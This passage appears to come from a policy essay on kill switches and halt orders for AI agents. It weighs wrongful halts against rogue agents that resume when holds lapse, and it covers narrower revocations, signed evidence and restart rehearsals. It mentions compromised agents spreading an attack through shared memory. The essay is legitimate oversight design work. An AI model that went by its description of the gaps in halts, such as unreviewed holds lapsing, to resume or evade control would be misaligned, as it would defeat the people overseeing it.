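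A halt could take effect immediately on fairly weak evidence but end after an hour unless a named person reviewed the evidence and confirmed the halt. This would preserve nearly all the speed of an immediate halt. It would also limit what an attacker could gain from a single false report, provided that the same evidence could not justify another halt.

The danger of letting unconfirmed holds lapse is that a rogue agent may resume because nobody confirmed its hold in time. Suppose an authority places holds on 100 rogue agents and 900 harmless ones, and its reviewers fail to look at 2% of each group in time. Two rogue agents resume if the unreviewed holds lapse, while 18 harmless agents stay stopped if those holds continue. Letting the holds lapse is therefore better unless a rogue agent that resumes does more than nine times as much harm as a harmless agent that stays stopped.

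Letting the halt lapse is probably better for the furniture shop's agents, but probably not for a model that can hack other companies. The system could keep such a model stopped but alert a second reviewer after 30 minutes and a senior manager after an hour. In the September incident, somebody acknowledged the alert within three minutes, so requiring confirmation within an hour would have been realistic.

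Short holds are also more harmful for agents than for most accounts. Someone who can't log in to a social network for an hour usually loses about an hour's use, but stopping an agent for even a minute can leave a payment half finished. The harm of a wrongful halt therefore has a fixed part, F, and a part that grows with time. If each hour does r units of harm, a halt of t hours does

W = F + r × t

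Suppose r is 5 and leaving a rogue agent active does 100 units of harm. If interruptions did no damage of their own, a one-hour halt would be justified once the probability of abuse exceeded 5/105, or about 5%. If each interruption did 50 units of damage, the threshold would be 55/155, or about 35%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rule that works for accounts may stop agents too readily.

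### Narrower orders and better evidence

The authority in the furniture shop example could have done much less damage by revoking a different credential. Revoking one worker's credential stops one agent, revoking the data sub-agent's stops five, and revoking the coordinator's stops all 16. Blycha and colleagues also allow for narrowing an agent's permissions instead of ending them all. For example, the data team could lose permission to copy records but keep permission to check which copies were complete.

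The July attack is a strong argument against always choosing the narrowest order. The shop's agents share short-term memory, so a compromised data worker might have influenced the payments team too. The authority could stop the data team completely and hold only large new payments while someone checked the shared memory. In either case, it should let the payments worker record the bank's answer, because this moves no money and prevents confusion later. If an attack were clearly spreading through the group, stopping all 16 agents would be justified despite the unfinished payment.

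Signed evidence would make false reports harder. If agents sign their requests, a website under attack can forward a signed request, and the authority can check in a fraction of a second which credential produced it. Neither a competitor nor someone using a similar name could produce the shop's signature without its secret key.

A thief with a stolen key can produce a valid signature. If that happens, the authority should revoke the credential but let the innocent owner have a new one promptly. A company under attack may have only its own unsigned logs, and refusing its report would give the attacker more time. A better rule would accept unsigned evidence for a one-hour hold but require signed evidence, or an investigation, for a permanent revocation.

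Penalties could deter some false accusers. Ramil and colleagues propose that owners put up collateral before their agents act, and an authority could ask accusers for collateral too. But this might discourage a small website from reporting a genuine attack, so the authority could instead act on the report first and charge a penalty later if it proved that the accuser had lied. This would not delay the response, but it would work only if the authority knew who the accuser was. Regular reporters, such as security companies, could register and leave a deposit in advance.

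A deposit would not deter a government department, and companies have little reason to resist its orders. According to Roll Call, the AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security charge companies that do not comply. Requiring the department to compensate the owners of wrongly halted agents would give officials a reason to check their evidence, though it might also make them hesitate during a real attack. If compensation covered only the time after the first hour, officials could halt an agent briefly as a precaution without being penalised.

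### Rehearsing the restart

California's governor signed an executive order on 18 September directing state officials to promote a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. OpenAI's automatic stop failed two days later, which is a good reason for such checks. But owners also need to know whether they can restart their agents, and a test that ends when the agents stop would not show that.

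The furniture shop could stop a test copy of its 16 agents at random moments and see what its staff could recover. It might find that the payments worker needed to give each instruction a unique number, so that the bank would recognise a repeated request and not pay it twice. The data workers might need to keep a permanent log of each batch and delete the originals only after checking the copies. Staff could also practise restarting the coordinator and sub-agents first and having them compare the shop's records with the bank's before any worker took a new action.

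Rehearsals cost money, and a small company may be tempted to skip them. But they happen before an emergency, so they do not delay a halt, and they can make an earlier halt justifiable. If better preparation cut an interruption's fixed damage from 50 units to 5, the threshold for a one-hour halt in the earlier calculation would fall from about 35% to about 9%.
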